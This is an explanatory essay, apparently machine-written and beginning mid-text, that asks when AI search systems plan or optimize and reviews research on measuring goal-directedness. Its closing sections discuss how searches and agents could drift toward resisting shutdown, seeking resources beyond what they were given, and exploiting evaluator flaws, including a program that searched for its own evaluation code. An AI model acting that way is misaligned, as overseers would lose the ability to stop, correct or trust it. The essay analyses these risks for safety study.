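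They also give a simple model of when search at run time is worthwhile. It measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining possibilities. If training supplies P bits in total and the system faces N tasks that have nothing in common, each task gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, where x is the search applied to that task and f(x) is the training needed to produce a network that can search that well. If a programmer supplies the search instead, f(x) is zero. With 1,000 bits of training and ten tasks, each task gets 100 bits, and ten more from search make little difference. With 1,000 tasks, training contributes one bit to each, and the ten bits from search dominate. Real tasks have a lot in common, which the model ignores, but it suggests why developers may want more search as they give models more varied work.

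Flint's *The ground of optimization* considers how a whole physical system behaves, regardless of its internal structure. An optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting states toward a small set of target states, and continues to do so after a disturbance. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, the next steps correct the change. A crew building a house will likewise replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A bottle with a cap is not an optimizing system, because water that gets out has no tendency to go back in.

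The result of this test on the seven searches depends on what someone disturbs. If the best candidate disappears from a best-of-100 pool, the program returns the second best. If half of an evolutionary population disappears, later rounds may well make up the loss. Both disturbances affect only the contents of a computer's memory. Once a filter has returned its answer, it doesn't respond if someone alters the answer or if the situation the answer describes changes. But if a site error empties a shopping cart, a web agent that observes the page and plans again can refill it. The agent's target states include part of the outside world, so it corrects for disturbances there.

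Flint also considers how small a change would redirect a system toward a different target, and suggests this property may be related to agency. A developer can redirect any of the seven searches by replacing the scorer. A tree is harder to redirect, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the genes in all its cells. Flint's definition doesn't specify how small the target set must be or how large a disturbance the system must survive, so it gives degrees of optimization rather than a sharp boundary.

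A search that uses a mistaken model of the world may also fail to optimize anything in the world. A commenter on Demski's essay makes this point in reply to another reader, who treats internal search as a special case of outward optimization. RAP can fail this way because it relies on a language model's predictions.

### The cases side by side

The four questions about adaptivity, forecasts, predicted effects and reversibility are narrower than any of these definitions, and they separate the cases better:

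| Search | Do earlier scores change later draws? | Does it forecast from unfinished work? | Does it predict the effects of actions? | Can it undo its steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | No, apart from early stopping | No | Only if the scorer judges plans | Yes, until someone uses the answer |
| Beam search | Yes | With a value model, but not when ranking by probability | Not for text, but yes for predicted trajectories | In principle, but it deletes the alternatives |
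| Monte Carlo tree search | Yes | Yes | Rarely; RAP is an exception | Yes |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes | No, it runs each tactic | Yes |
| Adaptive branching | Yes | No, it scores complete answers | No | Yes |
| Evolutionary program search | Yes | Mostly no | No, it runs each program | Yes, in isolation |
| Tree search over real actions | Yes | Yes | WebDreamer does; others try the action | Only with a reset or harmless actions |

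Only the first column changes once and stays that way, immediately after independent sampling. The answers in the other columns don't change in a consistent direction, so the order of the cases is not an order from filtering to planning. Adaptive branching and evolutionary search depend heavily on earlier results but mostly score finished programs as they stand, while ordinary Monte Carlo tree search makes forecasts.

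### Adaptivity and the bandit problem

Adaptivity is a reasonable place to draw the line between filtering and planning. Once scores affect later draws, a false score can shape later candidates, and the base distribution becomes a less useful guide to the result. Demski's small controller also first appears at this point.

A program that computes a square root by repeated estimates is adaptive, since each estimate depends on the last, but few people would say it plans. AB-MCTS is harder to classify because it treats search as a bandit problem. Demski counts bandit problems as control, even though pulling one lever doesn't change what the others pay, because the player receives every payout, good or bad, and so every choice affects the player's total.

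In AB-MCTS, only the best answer counts, so by Demski's reasoning it selects among answers, with a small controller that manages the budget. A company could use the same algorithm, with the same adaptivity, to improve its checkout page, scoring each candidate version by showing it to real customers. Every bad version would then lose sales, so each outcome would count and the search would become control.

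A search can also plan without being adaptive. Suppose a program draws 100 plans for cutting storage costs, all from the same prompt. A scorer predicts the company's bill under each plan, and the program returns the one with the lowest bill. No score affects any later draw, so the program is a filter. It is also a simple planner, because it chooses a course of action by comparing predicted consequences against a goal, all in one round. Adaptivity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for planning.

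### Forecasts, models and irreversible steps

Value estimates are a more promising place to draw the line between filtering and planning. They allow a search to keep a step for what it may lead to, even if the step achieves nothing by itself. Such a step is useful only as a means to an end, and reasoning about means and ends is a large part of planning.

However, a forecast doesn't have to include an explanation of how a step leads to success. AlphaProof's value output estimates only how many tactics remain, based on patterns in earlier proofs. A search can also plan without value estimates if it can follow every branch to the end, as a simple program can in tic-tac-toe.

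Defining planning as search that uses a model of consequences comes closest to the word's usual meaning. This definition distinguishes beam search over translations from beam search over predicted actions and rewards. But it gives an odd result for safety, because the agent that plans can be the one that does less damage. An agent that compares three kettles by ordering all three needs no model, while an agent that predicts the results and orders only one does. It can also be hard to tell whether a search has such a model. When GPT-4o rates a web page as "on the right track", the score could come from predicting what the next clicks will do or only from recognizing that the page looks relevant.

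Irreversible action matters more for harm and is close to what Demski means by control, but it doesn't require planning. A thermostat burns fuel that nobody can recover, and best-of-10 can destroy a company's backups if software automatically carries out the winning plan. A chess program can plan many moves ahead without being able to damage anything outside the game.

Whether a search plans is therefore separate from whether it can do lasting damage, and a developer can't infer either from how its draws depend on one another. The developer has to examine what its scores measure to find out whether it plans, and trace what happens to its actions and output to find out whether it can do lasting damage.

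### When the best answer is an agent

The paperclip story in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* gives a reason to think the line between filtering and planning matters less than it seems. In the story, a text predictor writes a script that would run the predictor in a loop. It does this without any hidden motive, because training has optimized it to give good answers and setting up an agent is an effective way to get a lot of paperclips.

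The essay then considers some obvious restrictions, each of which excludes one dangerous answer but leaves others that would work about as well. If the user forbids the model to call itself, the model can suggest calling a different one. If the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the best advice may involve self-replicating machines.

A plain filter over plans has the same weakness. Suppose one plan in 500 sets up an autonomous agent, and the scorer ranks those plans highest because it predicts they will produce the most paperclips. Best-of-1,000 will then return such a plan about 86% of the time, even though no part of the search is adaptive or has the goal of creating an agent.

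The essay accepts that agents pose a risk, because people can more easily leave a dangerous plan alone when no agent is trying to carry it out. At the end of the essay, the user reads the script and decides not to run it.

One commenter objects that the essay treats agency and optimization power as independent. The commenter argues that they are clearly not independent under any reasonable definitions, and that the idea seems plausible only when people discuss them too abstractly.

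The two positions suggest different precautions for a filter over plans. If the essay is right, a generator with no goals can still propose a dangerous plan, so people need to understand what a plan would do before they carry it out. If the commenter is right, a generator that can propose very powerful plans is probably already agent-like. People would then have to examine the generator too, since its plans might serve some aim of its own, and reading the plans might not reveal this. A weaker generator would avoid that problem, but its plans would also be weaker.

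AlphaProof shows that a system can optimize strongly with little agency in the everyday sense, at least within formal mathematics. This counts against a strict version of the objection. The same may not be true of plans about the world, because generating good ones requires predicting how people, companies and machines will respond, and a system that can do that has much of what an agent needs.

### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

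Deciding between these positions would be easier if researchers could measure how goal-directed a system is. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from a standard philosophical account of agency as the capacity to act in ways that mental states such as goals can explain. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps predict the system's behavior.

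Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares two predictions of what a system will do, one based on it pursuing a particular goal with some level of competence and the other on it acting at random. In their example, a mouse goes toward some cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20%. The best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, while a random prediction has −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions.

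A plain filter can also score well on this measure. Suppose a generator answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, so its goal-directedness toward correct answers is zero. Best-of-3 sampling with a perfect scorer raises its accuracy to 87.5% and its score to 0.32, which is higher than the first mouse's score. The measure shows how well a goal predicts behavior, but it doesn't distinguish a system that plans from one that filters.

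The measure is zero for anything the system can't affect, as it should be, but it depends heavily on which effects researchers choose to examine. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so applying the measure to a language model's own text would reveal little. They tested it only on policies in a small simulated grid, where scores fell toward zero as the policies became more random. When they enlarged the goal area, the optimal policies for the larger area scored lower on that goal, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. Those policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so they still looked strongly directed toward the narrower goal of reaching only those squares.

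Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate how hard a model tries from how capable it is. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities toward a given goal, and measure it as

(actual performance − random performance)/(performance at full capability − random performance).

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give an average height of 14 centimeters, the model reaches 17, and it would reach 18 by using all its abilities, then its score is (17 − 14)/(18 − 14) = 3/4.

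Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's full capability by testing each part of a task separately, such as measuring blocks with a noisy instrument, and then simulating how well a model with those abilities could do on the whole task. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current ones.

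We can't tell from a system's behavior alone whether it isn't pursuing a goal or is pursuing it with a mistaken picture of its surroundings. For this reason, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined a model's internal activations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, find its way through grids with walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance. But when a grid contained a key with no door to open, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs.

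Arghal and colleagues then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The reconstructions were about 70% accurate, showing roughly where the agent and goal were but locating walls poorly. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from a faulty map and not from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the agreement could be chance, however, because there are only four moves and often more than one is optimal.

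Other probes could predict the agent's upcoming moves. The best probe identified the next move 66% of the time from activations recorded after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 42% from activations recorded before. It got the first five moves right only 7% of the time, though random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time. When the researchers altered the activations directly, the model's choice of move changed only if they intervened in all layers at once. They therefore leave open whether the decoded maps and plans cause the model's behavior.

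*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) includes a causal test in its definition of planning. Under its definition, a model is planning for a later word if two conditions hold. First, an internal feature active at an earlier point must represent that word. Second, suppressing the feature must change the next word and at least one word in between, and prevent the later word from appearing.

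Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, planned rhymes in this way. Given a line ending in "grab it", it represented "rabbit" before starting the next line. Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller Google model, ended its line with "habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no feature that met both conditions. Gemma's rhyme seemed to come from cues about sound and meaning that combined only at the last word.

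On programming tasks, Gemma sometimes planned and sometimes didn't, even within one answer. In one task, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. A feature representing that "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that precedes it. When researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. This kind of planning is much narrower than choosing actions for their consequences, since the model only has to prepare for a word it will write later.

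None of the four studies measured a complete search system. MacDermott and colleagues tested simple policies, and the other three studies tested language models without an external search program. Everitt and colleagues mention Tree of Thoughts as a possible extension, but their formula would have to be applied carefully there, because a search program can make up for a generator that doesn't use its full capability. If researchers estimated full capability from the generator alone, they could underestimate what the combined system can do and give it a score above 1.

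Studying only the generator's activations could also miss progress that accumulates outside it, as it does in AlphaEvolve. Researchers can read the outer program's objective and selection rule in its code, but they can't tell from the code what a learned scorer rewards or whether the generator has aims that the search happens to favor.

### Resources and interruption

Many arguments about dangerous AI rely on the claim that almost any long-term goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, because both help it succeed. Everitt and colleagues consider excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for this behavior. Whether the behavior could arise in a search depends on what the search can affect and which results score highly.

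A search can deliberately seek resources only if its available actions include ways to get them and its score depends on what happens afterwards. It must also represent the connection between resources and success, for example by predicting that more computing time would make success more likely. To resist interruption, it would have to represent that someone might stop it, that being stopped would prevent success, and that one of its actions could prevent the interruption.

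Best-of-n over algebra answers doesn't meet any of these conditions. The program stops after n draws, and keeping it running wouldn't raise any answer's score. If the candidates are plans, the winning plan may call for buying servers or blocking an administrator's access, and the danger is in carrying it out. The filter isn't selecting for its own survival, because the plans' scores don't depend on what happens to the filter.

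More computing time would help AlphaProof find proofs, but none of its tactics can obtain more time. Its proof states describe only mathematics, not the computer that runs the search or the person who might turn it off, so the search can't select states in which it keeps running.

Evolutionary search could favor programs that seek resources, even if neither the generator nor the selection rule represents resources as useful. Suppose a flaw in the evaluator lets a program take extra processor time, and the extra time improves its score. Selection on results can then spread the trick through the population, just as it was enough to produce the evolved program that searched for its own evaluation code.

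Web and software agents come closest to meeting the conditions for deliberate behavior. They may open accounts, change permissions or start new processes, and their scores often depend on completing a task. An agent that predicts consequences in text could describe what would happen if an administrator ended its session. The agents that Koh and colleagues tested had little scope for this because they could take only five actions, on sites that the researchers reset.

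Longer tasks would give agents more reason to keep running. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect a goal only through certain intermediate conditions, the system will seem at least as goal-directed toward those conditions as toward the goal. Suppose an agent's decisions on Monday can affect a report due on Friday only through the state of its files and processes on Thursday. Its behavior will then look at least as goal-directed toward Thursday's state as toward the report. That state includes whether the agent is still running, although the theorem applies to the state as a whole, not to this part specifically.

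Trial and error could produce the same tendency without any prediction. If a developer scores interrupted runs as failures, a search that learns from those scores will favor states in which interruptions are rare, including states where the agent has made itself harder to stop. Leaving interrupted runs out of the scores would remove that pressure. This change wouldn't help with an agent that compares predicted outcomes, because it could still predict that a task nobody finishes will score zero.
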